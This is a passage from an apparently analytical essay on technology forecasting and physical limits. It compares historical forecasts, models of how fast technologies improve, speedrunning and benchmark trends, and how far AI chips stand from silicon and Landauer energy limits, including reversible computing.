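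A curve fitted to growth that has already slowed will put the ceiling close to the current level, even if something other than a ceiling caused the slowdown. A forecaster who fitted such a curve to the matrix multiplication record in early 2026 would have put the lowest possible exponent at about 2.37, shortly before OpenAI's models reached 2.25. The curve would have correctly described the diminishing returns of one method, but the forecaster couldn't have used it to predict what a different method would achieve.

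### Which limits held

The table shows what each forecaster assumed and what happened.

| Forecast | Assumption that failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lienhard, 1979: no significant improvement in steam plants | Engineers had used up what their materials allowed | From about 40% to 49%, or 64% with a gas turbine |
| Modem engineers, mid-1990s: about 33,600 bits per second | Data would always pass through the exchange's rounding | Downloads at up to 56,000 |
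| Chip roadmaps, early 2000s: leakage dominates by the late 2000s | Transistor design and falling voltages would follow the old pattern | Less than 2% of a processor's energy in 2014 |
| Kish, 2002: Moore's law could end by 2010 | Supply voltages would keep falling | Transistor counts kept rising |
| Frank, 2005: 10 billion operations per second per watt for the chips of the day | 10,000 electrons per signal, which Frank expected to change | 73 billion in 2026 |
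| Huebner, 2005: 85% of an economic limit | Innovation per person follows a bell curve | No direct count, but patents per person passed their old peak |

No law of nature failed in any of these cases. Several forecasters started from a valid law but added assumptions about equipment or trends that engineers could change. A forecaster can therefore test a stated limit by asking which of the numbers behind it someone could change.

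Paradigm limits can last when they follow from the physics of a precisely defined device. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a solar cell made from one semiconductor could turn at most about 30% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. A single material wastes part of the energy in blue light and can't absorb most infrared light. After more than sixty years, the best silicon cells still convert just under 28%, and the limit for silicon is about 29%. Cells that add a layer of another material on top of the silicon have passed 34%, but Shockley and Queisser's limit doesn't apply to them because they use more than one semiconductor.

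The limit on a single exposure in chip manufacturing has held too. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and the narrowest lines they can print in a regular pattern are

smallest line width = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35 gives a limit of 36 nanometres. To make finer patterns, chipmakers first used several exposures for each layer and later switched to light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

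In both cases, the limit would have given a correct forecast of the device's performance but a wrong one of when solar power would stop gaining efficiency or circuits would stop shrinking. Much the same is true of Lienhard's claim about steam plants.

Forecasters have also overestimated how much room a technology had to improve. The chip industry once expected 10 GHz processors, and many computer scientists believed that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2.

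The cases in the table can't show how often stated limits fail, because failed predictions are much easier to find than successful ones. People enjoy retelling an expert's mistake, but few write about a limit that held. Suppose experts state 100 limits and 80 hold. If people remember half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, they will remember ten failures and four successes. The failure rate among the remembered cases will be 71%, although the true rate is 20%.

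A fairer test would score every prediction in a complete set, such as all the limits in an old semiconductor roadmap. It would need to score the limits on particular devices separately from the broader claims people drew from them, since a device limit can be correct even when the broader claim is wrong.

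## Does more room for improvement mean faster improvement?

Even if a forecaster knew the true limit of every technology, expecting the one with the most headroom to improve fastest would make sense only if technologies with more headroom tended to improve faster. Engines, clocks and smelters showed no such link, but they are only a few cases. Theories of how technologies improve, and records from many more technologies, allow a broader test.

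### Two ways a ceiling could affect growth

On the logistic curve Ord uses, a technology at 1% of its ceiling improves almost as fast as it would with no ceiling, for example by 19.8% a year instead of 20%. The equation doesn't tie the initial growth rate to the height of the ceiling, so a technology with a distant ceiling can improve quickly or slowly. If chance events push yearly growth up or down by about 10 percentage points, it would take roughly 10,000 years of data to tell 19.8% from 20% with reasonable confidence.

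*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated trends and found that growth curves are still popular, but that their success depends on choosing a curve that suits the technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) warns that short stretches of a noisy exponential trend can look S-shaped, and that this resemblance disappears in longer records.

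A different equation would make headroom decisive. The economist Jovanovic (1995) describes a popular learning curve in which the yearly gain is proportional to the remaining gap:

dq/dt = b(c − q)

Here q is efficiency, c is its maximum and b is the speed of learning. Dividing the equation by q gives a proportional growth rate of b(c/q − 1), where c/q is the headroom. If b is 1% a year, a technology with a headroom of 11 improves at 10% a year, and one with a headroom of 101 improves at 100% a year.

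The equation fits the history of whole technologies badly, though it may suit a worker getting used to a new machine. It implies that the rate of improvement falls by about half each time performance doubles, starting with the first doubling. Mechanical clocks used up about five orders of magnitude of headroom between the Middle Ages and 1904, so their rate of improvement should have fallen about 100,000-fold, but it stayed near 2% a year.

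*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) offers a more plausible theory in which a gap matters. Applied researchers search among possibilities that basic research has opened up, and their productivity depends on the gap between the technology in use and basic knowledge. If society puts constant effort into both kinds of research, basic knowledge eventually determines the pace of progress, and more applied research shrinks the gap without permanently raising that pace. A large gap could simply mean that few people are working on applications.

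### Searching for better designs

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns, called experience curves, for many products. Costs typically fall by 20% per doubling, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th.

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explained this pattern as the result of random search. Engineers try designs from a fixed population of possibilities and keep the cheapest one found so far. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) includes a version of the model with an explicit minimum cost.

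Call that floor cmin, and suppose that near the floor the chance of a random design costing less than c is proportional to (c − cmin)^k. The exponent k measures how rare good designs are. If k is 3, designs half as far from the floor are eight times rarer. After n designs, the best one costs about

cmin + A × n^(−1/k)

where A sets the starting distance from the floor. The table uses A = 999.

| Designs tried | k = 3, floor of 1 | k = 3, floor of 0.01 | k = 6, floor of 0.01 |
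|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 100 | 316 |
| 1 million | 11 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 1 trillion | 1.1 | 0.11 | 10 |

Lowering the floor from 1 to 0.01 raises the initial headroom from 1,000 to about 100,000, but the cost after a million designs is only 9% lower than it would be with the original floor. Raising k from 3 to 6 leaves the headroom unchanged but slows progress so much that engineers need a million designs, rather than a thousand, to reach a cost of 100.

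The curve bends later when the floor is lower. With k = 3, the remaining distance shrinks to the size of the floor after about 10^9 designs if the floor is 1, and after about 10^15 if it is 0.01.

Progress per year also depends on how quickly engineers try new designs. If the total number of designs tried doubles every three years, costs far above the floor fall by 7.4% a year with k = 3 and by 3.8% with k = 6. The lower floor would postpone the bend by about 60 years without changing either rate. If engineers instead try the same number of designs every year, progress slows even with unlimited headroom, because with k = 3 the total must grow eightfold each time the cost halves.

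### Why some designs are harder to improve

Changing one part of a machine often forces changes elsewhere. A more powerful engine, for example, may need a stronger frame and a bigger cooling system. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) adds such interactions to Muth's model. In each attempt, an engineer chooses a part to change, and that part and the d − 1 others that depend on it get new random costs. The engineer keeps the change only if the combined cost of those d parts falls.

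Success gets rarer as d rises, because several parts have to turn out well at once. Over many attempts, the total cost falls in proportion to

attempts^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γd is 1, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 50%. If γd is 3, each doubling cuts it by about 20%, which is the typical figure for experience curves. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate.

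The lowest possible cost in this model is zero, so every technology in it has unlimited room to improve, but the technologies still improve at very different speeds.

The model also produces plateaus. In one simulated design with seven parts, the worst part could improve only through changes that affected four parts at once. That part came to dominate the total cost, which barely changed for long periods and then dropped sharply when a change succeeded. Another design had four equally difficult parts and improved much more steadily, because a setback in one mattered less.

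Real engineers don't choose changes at random, and McNerney and colleagues accept that knowledge of science and past designs should help engineers do better. As a test, they proposed mapping the links between parts in real technologies and comparing them with historical rates of improvement, but they did not do this.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, combined interactions with two other influences:

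improvement rate = growth rate of ideas × scaling ÷ interactions

Scaling is how strongly performance responds to a change in size. Making a chip's features 10% smaller allows about 37% more computation in the same volume, because the gain depends on the cube of the feature size. Making a blast furnace 10% larger in each dimension raises its output per dollar by only about 10%. The scaling factor is 3 for the chip and 1 for the furnace. Suppose useful ideas grow by 12% a year, and a change affects one part of the chip but three parts of the furnace. The chip then improves by about 36% a year and the furnace by about 4%.

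Basnet and Magee also simulated what happens when the supply of ideas is limited. New ideas in the simulation come from combining old ones, so the number of basic ideas determines the number of possible combinations. Five basic ideas allow 31 combinations, ten allow 1,023, and twenty allow more than a million. Advances in science occasionally add another basic idea.

When new basic ideas arrived slowly, the pool of ideas grew at 3.9% a year if it started with five basic ideas, 11.7% with ten and 11.9% with twenty. A ceiling of 31 (five basic ideas) slowed growth badly, but raising it from about a thousand (ten) to about a million (twenty) made almost no difference, although the pool that started with ten stalled later. When new basic ideas arrived quickly, even the pool that started with five grew at 12.3%, because its ceiling kept rising.

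These results depend on the simulation giving each attempted combination the same chance of success until the combinations run out. If good ideas get rarer long before then, growth would slow earlier.

### Which technologies improve fastest

Measured rates of improvement vary widely. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) gives a range of 3.1% to 65% a year, from a study of 28 technologies, and describes the rates as roughly constant over time. The slowest technology takes more than twenty years to double its performance, and the fastest takes less than a year and a half.

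Patent citations predict these differences fairly well. Patents cite earlier patents, and these citations form a network. Singh and colleagues measured each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on the paths that connect other patents, adjusted for its age and field. Across 30 technologies with known rates of improvement, the average centrality of a technology's patents had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of its rate, and so accounts for about 64% of the variation in that logarithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a technology whose average centrality is 0.1 higher has an estimated rate nearly twice as high.

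Singh and colleagues then estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of the American patents they examined. The average was 19% a year, and more than four-fifths were below 25%. The twenty fastest all involved software, while the slowest included candles, handles and clothes hangers. Candles improve at an estimated 2.8% a year, although their headroom is about 2,500.

The highest estimates are the least certain. They reach 229% a year, while none of the 28 measured technologies exceeded 65%, and researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. Fast progress may also partly cause centrality, since inventors in other fields have more reason to build on a technology that is improving quickly.

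Headroom might still affect speed indirectly, by attracting more researchers to fields where they expect large gains. If so, fields with more research should improve faster. Singh and colleagues used the number of patents in a field as a rough measure of research effort and found that it explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates of improvement. This is weak evidence against the idea, because companies in some industries patent far more of their inventions than companies in others.

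### Comparing headroom with speed

No published study seems to have measured headroom across many technologies and compared it with their rates of improvement. Koh and Magee come closest, finding that over roughly a century, information technology improved by 19% to 37% a year on their measures, and energy technology by 3% to 13%.

Information technology also has far more headroom, so this comparison seems to support a link between headroom and faster improvement. Koh and Magee doubt that energy technologies improve more slowly because they are older and closer to saturation, since they were slower throughout the period studied. They suspect the reason is that parts that carry a lot of power heat up, waste energy and disturb their neighbours, so engineers have to design them together. Parts that carry only information are easier to improve separately. They acknowledge that other causes, such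 as differences in demand, could contribute.

Some of their data allow a cleaner comparison, between technologies that do the same job. Any physical limit on that job applies to both technologies, so the one that performs worse has more headroom. Capacitors store about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries, and they have improved faster, at 14.8% a year against 2.8%. Power transmission gives the opposite result. In 1890, electric lines already outperformed ropes, belts and shafts by a factor of perhaps 100, measured as power carried multiplied by distance. Mechanical transmission had more headroom but improved by 0.7% a year, while electric lines improved by 13.2%.

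The next table compares headroom with speed of improvement in eight cases with reasonably good figures. The limit for computers assumes one electron per signal, and the headroom for airliners is measured against the speed of a spacecraft in low orbit.

| Technology | Period | Headroom at the start | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | 1400–1920 | at least 10^16 | 2.3% |
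| Computer operations per joule | from 2005 | about 10,000 | about 29% |
| Electric lighting | 1880–1960 | about 2,500 | 6.4% |
| Steam engines | 1742–1843 | about 110 | 3.1% |
| Airliner speed | since 1958 | at least 30 | about 0% |
| Pig iron | past two centuries | 12–33 | 1.0–1.5% |
| Desalination, separation step | early 1970s–2011 | 14 | 5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 1977–2001 | 1.8 | 2.4% |

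The correlation between the technologies' rankings by headroom and by speed of improvement is about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. With only eight cases, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about half the time. Leaving out clocks alone raises the correlation to about 0.6. The sample is not random and is too small to rule out a moderate link. It does rule out a reliable one, because clocks had at least a trillion times more headroom than computers and improved far more slowly.

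### Forecasting without knowing the limit

Forecasters can often do reasonably well without including a limit in their models. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) tested experience curves on 51 products and technologies. It repeatedly fitted a curve to a few years of past data, used the curve to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The model has no term for a minimum cost, but its errors were broadly the size that the paper's theory predicted.

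Forecasts based only on time did about as well as those based on cumulative production. The two methods give nearly the same forecasts when production grows steadily. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% every year.

In the simplest version of the model, the typical error for a forecast τ years ahead is

σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

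where σ is the size of the random yearly changes and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from uncertainty about the trend. With random changes of 10% a year and five past changes to learn from, a forecast is typically off by about 11% after one year and by a factor of 1.7 after ten.

The error from ignoring a distant ceiling is tiny by comparison. Suppose a technology starts with a headroom of 100 and improves along a logistic curve at about 10% a year. Leaving out the ceiling would make a ten-year forecast less than 2% too high.

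Video game speedrunning provides a good test of forecasting near an unknown limit. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible under agreed rules. Every game has a minimum time, but usually nobody knows what it is. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) analysed 1,731 world records in 25 speedrun categories.

They found that the percentage improvement from each record to the next shrinks as a power of the number of records so far:

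improvement ≈ a × t^β

where t is the number of the record. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so quickly that record times approach a floor above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the times eventually fall towards zero. The average was −0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.01 to −0.86, so the data could not settle whether there was a floor, even though no one can finish a game in zero seconds.

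Small changes in β also change the floor a lot. With the typical starting improvement of about 8%, the floor is 43% of the first record when β is −1.1 and 19% when β is −1.05.

Erdil and Sevilla could still predict the records. They fitted their model to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of later improvements with an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no change. A related model also clearly beat the no-change forecast when predicting record times eight weeks ahead.

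The speedrunning data fit poorly with the simplest search model, in which players make random attempts at a constant rate. Under that model, each record would be much harder to beat than the last. If 10% of attempts would beat the current record, beating it takes about ten attempts. Typically, only 5% of attempts would beat the new record, so the next one would take about twenty. The wait between records should eventually grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time, but the actual waits stayed constant or grew slowly.

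The model can fit the data if the number of attempts grows exponentially, or if players find better ways to search. Erdil and Sevilla object that this makes the model too flexible, because it can fit almost any data if one can choose both the rate of search and the distribution of results. The search model is therefore more useful for explaining why more headroom doesn't always mean faster improvement than for predicting how fast a particular technology will improve.

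Erdil and Sevilla also analysed 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. β was about −0.6, so improvements shrank more slowly than in speedrunning. They took this as a sign that AI systems were still far from the lowest achievable error rates, and expected progress to slow more sharply as systems approached them.

That inference is weaker than the speedrunning result. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, too few to show whether they followed a power law. Erdil and Sevilla also measured progress on a scale with no maximum, where cutting errors from 10% to 1% counts about as much as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. Mislabelled questions put a floor under a benchmark's error rate, but that floor would be visible only once errors had become rare.

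Their model implies that roughly one in every fifty improvements should be about ten times larger than recent ones. A forecaster can use this rate to allow for sudden advances in AI without knowing how far the systems are from their limits, but it can't be used to predict when the next jump will come.

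## How far are AI chips from their physical limits?

Forecasters can rarely tell from trend data where a technology's limit lies, so for chip efficiency they calculate it from physics. Modern processors do roughly 10^15 times as many computations per joule as ENIAC, a computer from 1946, according to Ho and colleagues. Estimates of how much more efficient AI chips could become range from a factor of about 200 to a factor of about three million, because forecasters use different limits.

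### The least heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Take a bit of memory that is equally likely to hold a zero or a one, and reset it to zero. The bit had two possible states before the reset and has only one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes an amount of heat equal to

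kT ln 2

At 300 K (27 °C), this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes this figure as far above what hardware achieves.

Ordinary chips erase information all the time. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a processor, takes in two bits and outputs a one only if both are ones. If the output is zero, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and if the chip keeps only the output, the inputs can't be recovered.

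Cooling a chip doesn't get around the limit. At 4 K the minimum energy is 1/75 of its value at 300 K, but the work of refrigerating the chip brings the total back to at least kT ln 2 at 300 K.

Forethought converts the limit on erasures into a limit on arithmetic. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10 erasures per operation. At about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought estimates that chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 OOMs.

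The figure of 10 applies to a computer that discards its inputs after every operation. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues count erasures over a whole computation instead. In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026), they give the minimum energy as

kT ln 2 × (information in the inputs − information in the output)

with information measured in bits. Suppose a computer multiplies two matrices of 8-bit numbers, each with 1,000 rows and columns. The inputs hold at most 16 million bits, and the usual method takes about two billion multiplications and additions. The minimum is then at most 0.008 erasures per operation, over a thousand times fewer than Forethought's 10, so the limit on FLOP/J rises by more than three OOMs. To approach it, a chip would have to carry out all the intermediate steps without erasing anything, which ordinary chips can't do.

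### A limit for silicon chips

Forethought's limit applies to any computer that discards its inputs in this way, whatever it is made of. Ho and colleagues estimated a paradigm limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's digital chips. They left out analog and optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, carbon nanotubes, and circuits that recover the energy they use.

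In their model, a chip loses energy by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them. The energy per operation is

E = N × S + N × c × L × V²

where N is the number of transistors that switch, S is the energy each switch loses, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of wire charged and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume one wire for each switch, and they estimate the best values that future chips could reach for operations on 4-bit numbers.

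| Quantity | Range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 10 to 350 times kT ln 2 |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre | Today's chips are at the upper end |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

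The range for switches is wide because only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in each cycle, while a real chip also needs transistors to control the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues checked this overhead on the H100, an AI chip NVIDIA launched in 2022. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare 16-bit multiplier.

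Ho and colleagues then calculated the limit for many random combinations of values from these ranges. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 OOMs, or a factor of five in either direction.

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the work, and so the energy. A 16-bit operation should therefore take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the silicon limit to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. The limit is about 207 times that, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

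Even 207 may be too high, because the model covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that fetching a single bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips avoid most of this by using each number many times before fetching another. If arithmetic became 200 times more efficient and memory didn't, memory would use most of the energy long before arithmetic reached its limit.

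### Why silicon can't get close to Landauer's limit

At the silicon limit, a 4-bit operation uses 2.1 × 10^-16 joules, enough to erase 74,000 bits at Landauer's minimum. By Forethought's reasoning, the operation needs to erase only about five bits, which leaves a gap of about 15,000-fold. The middle values of Ho and colleagues' ranges show where this gap comes from.

| Source of the gap | Factor |
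|---|---|
| 300 switches per operation, not 5 erasures | 60 |
| Each switch loses 60 times kT ln 2 | 60 |
| Wires lose about as much as transistors | 2 |
| Uncertainty: when either loss is high, it dominates the total | 2 |

Switches need so much energy because chips have to be reliable. A transistor holds its value behind an energy barrier, and the chance that random heat carries it over the barrier is very roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. At 60 times that height, or about 42 kT, the chance is less than one in 10^18. But the H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so if a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, the chip would still make about ten errors a second. Raising the barrier to 60 kT would reduce that to about one error every three months. A little more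 energy therefore makes a chip much more reliable, but engineers can't save much energy without making the chip unusable.

Wires are hard to improve because making them thinner barely changes their capacitance per metre, which stayed about the same in industry figures from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation could reduce this capacitance by at most a factor of about four, the reduction from replacing silicon dioxide, a standard insulator, with empty space. Wires can also be made shorter, but mainly by shrinking the transistors they connect.

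Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, since the energy lost in a wire is proportional to the voltage squared. In theory, a transistor could work at 36 millivolts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, making the two states hard to tell apart. Studies of multipliers and other circuits found that energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts, because below that, the added energy lost to leakage exceeds the savings from lower voltage. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts or more. Moving from 0.5 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy lost in wires by a factor of six, so the estimated limit depends considerably on which minimum is used.

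### From headroom to years

Multiplying the number of doublings in a headroom by the doubling time gives how long the headroom would last at a constant pace. A headroom of 207 times is 7.7 doublings, and one of 6.5 OOMs is 21.6 doublings. The table below uses doubling times of 1.5 years for computers before 2000, 2.7 years for computers after 2000, and two years for leading AI chips, the last from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

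| Limit | Headroom | Doubling every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, from the H100 | 207 | 12 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| Landauer, from 2025 chips | 3 million | 32 years | 43 years | 58 years |

If the pace of improvement stays constant, chips will reach the silicon limit in the 2040s and Landauer's limit in the 2080s (last column). These dates are not forecasts, because the constant pace is assumed without a reason to expect it. On a logistic curve that starts at the same pace, chips would reach only half the silicon limit after 21 years and 90% of it after 29 years. Engineers might also run into another constraint first, or replace CMOS with something else.

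The past slowdown shows that distance from the physical limit is a poor guide to the pace of improvement. Extrapolating back from the H100 at one doubling every 2.7 years puts chips in 2000 more than a factor of 50,000 from the silicon limit. Growth on a logistic curve would hardly slow at that distance, but the doubling time still rose from 1.5 to 2.7 years. Someone who relied on distance alone in 2000 would have expected the old pace to last for decades.

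### AI chips in 2026

NVIDIA's current flagship AI chip, Rubin, is much faster than the H100, partly because it uses far more power. MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) lists 700 watts for the H100, 1,200 for the B200 that followed it, and 2,300 for Rubin. Tom's Hardware traces the 2,300-watt figure to an unofficial source and notes that NVIDIA originally announced 1,800 watts.

NVIDIA gives Rubin's speed at several precisions (the number of bits used for each number). The table below divides these speeds by 2,300 watts to get efficiency. For the silicon limit, it uses Ho and colleagues' rule that halving the number of bits quarters the energy.

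| Precision | H100, FLOP/J | Rubin, FLOP/J | Improvement | Silicon limit, FLOP/J | Rubin's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2-fold | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150 |
| 4-bit | not offered | 1.5 × 10^13 | – | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310 |

If Rubin drew only 1,800 watts at these speeds, its efficiencies would be 28% higher. For four-bit operations, the table uses a speed of 35 × 10^15 a second rather than NVIDIA's highest advertised speed of 50 × 10^15. The higher figure is "sparse", meaning it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

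Rubin performs about 11 times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as the H100 does with 16-bit numbers, but each operation is much less precise. At 16 bits, the gain is only about 20% in four years, and Rubin is less efficient than Meta's MTIA, an AI chip that Epoch AI listed in 2024 at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J. At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, which is about one doubling every 2.8 years and close to the long-run pace since 2000. NVIDIA presumably put most of its effort into 8-bit and 4-bit circuits because AI developers had moved to shorter numbers.

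Chip designers can't keep relying on lower precision, because a number needs at least one bit. Starting from 4 bits, they can halve the length only twice more, and AI models may not work well with fewer bits.

Headroom also depends on precision. The H100's headroom was 207 at 16 bits but about 415 at 8 bits, because halving the bits only doubled its speed while the theoretical limit rose fourfold. At 8 bits, Rubin is 6.6 OOMs from Forethought's version of Landauer's limit. That is slightly further than Forethought's estimate for 2025, which uses a round figure of 10^13 FLOP/J, higher than Rubin achieves at 8 bits.

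The energy efficiency of scientific computing, which mostly uses 64-bit numbers, has barely improved lately. The most efficient supercomputer performed 72.7 billion operations per joule in November 2024, according to TOP500 (2024). KAIROS beat that by less than 1% in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), and still led the efficiency ranking in June 2026. Rubin's rated 64-bit speed works out to only about 14 billion operations per joule. A forecaster who followed 64-bit efficiency would conclude that progress had stopped, whereas each chip's best advertised figure would suggest that it had sped up.

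The useful work a chip system does per joule can grow faster than its FLOP/J. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports tests in which early Rubin systems running a large language model did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. This gain combines lower precision, faster memory, better links between chips and better software, so it can't be compared with a limit on FLOP/J.

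Transistors themselves are improving more slowly. In June 2026, IBM presented a chip technology that stacks transistors vertically and fits almost 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. IBM expects products within about five years. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that the technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one IBM presented in 2021, which is an improvement of at most 11% a year. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 50 years if transistors provided all the gains.

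### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle calculate without erasing any. For example, a Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both ones. If the third bit starts as a zero, it ends up holding the same result as an AND gate, and the first two bits are unchanged. Applying the gate again turns the third bit back into a zero.

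A whole program can work the same way, which is called reversible computing. The computer calculates a result, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards to clear everything else. This takes about twice as many steps, plus memory for the intermediate results, but no known law sets a minimum energy per operation. Takahashi and Hayashi add the condition that blank memory counts as a resource. A computer that keeps using fresh memory without spending energy to clear it only seems to beat the limit.

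Chips need another change to benefit from this. An ordinary circuit connects a wire straight to the power supply, which wastes ½CV² as heat however good the transistor is, where C is the wire's capacitance. Later the circuit drains the stored charge and wastes as much again. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and then lets the charge flow back to the supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss when charging through a resistance R over a time T as

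(RC/T) × CV²

provided that T is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural response time. If T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of what the ordinary circuit wastes while charging. Doubling T halves it again.

Slowing down a real circuit saves energy only up to a point. The circuit loses some energy at any speed, and its transistors leak current for as long as each operation lasts. Below a certain speed, the extra leakage outweighs the savings.

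Thornton explains why adiabatic circuits benefit from reversible logic. To return the charge on a wire, the circuit needs information about the wire's value. If it has erased that information, it has to discard the charge and lose the full switching energy, which in today's circuits is about a million times Landauer's minimum. By avoiding that erasure, reversible logic could save energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit.

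The main drawback of reversible chips is speed. Running one at half speed cuts the energy lost per operation by about half, but the same work then takes two chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a second chip would add $30,000 to save about $1,500 in electricity. The trade would make sense only if chips became much cheaper relative to power, or if heat were the main constraint.

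### Reversible hardware so far

The most advanced test so far is Ice River, a chip from the London start-up Vaire Computing. In August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy.

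Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that an ordinary circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as Ice River's adder, which matches the 30% saving, and 1.77 times as much as a simple bank of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. The chip ran at 500 megahertz, under a third of the H100's clock speed. Hannah Earley, a founder of Vaire, told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple and put more work into the power supply.

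A factor of 1.41 is about one year's improvement for leading AI chips at Epoch AI's rate of 40%. Ice River also uses a much older manufacturing process than current AI chips, so its result shows that energy recovery works but not that it can beat the best ordinary chips.

Earlier projects stalled at a similar stage. DeBenedictis (2026), an engineer who has long worked on reversible logic, counts about a dozen programmes that built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a commercial product. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil in the power supply that stores the returned energy between cycles. An inductor loses roughly 2π/Q of its energy each cycle, where Q is its quality factor. With a Q of 60, the power supply loses about 10% per cycle, so even lossless logic couldn't cut energy use more than about tenfold.

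DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which lose far less energy and store more of it in a small area. They need very low temperatures, so they would first be used in chips that already run cold. One candidate is Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 K and gives off up to 165 milliwatts. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of inductors over the same area could handle 425 milliwatts.

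This is much harder for AI chips, because the power supply has to store and return nearly all the energy that an ordinary chip would turn into heat. A chip like the B200 would need hundreds of inductor layers. DeBenedictis suggests stacking them with methods used to make flash memory, but nobody has built such a chip.

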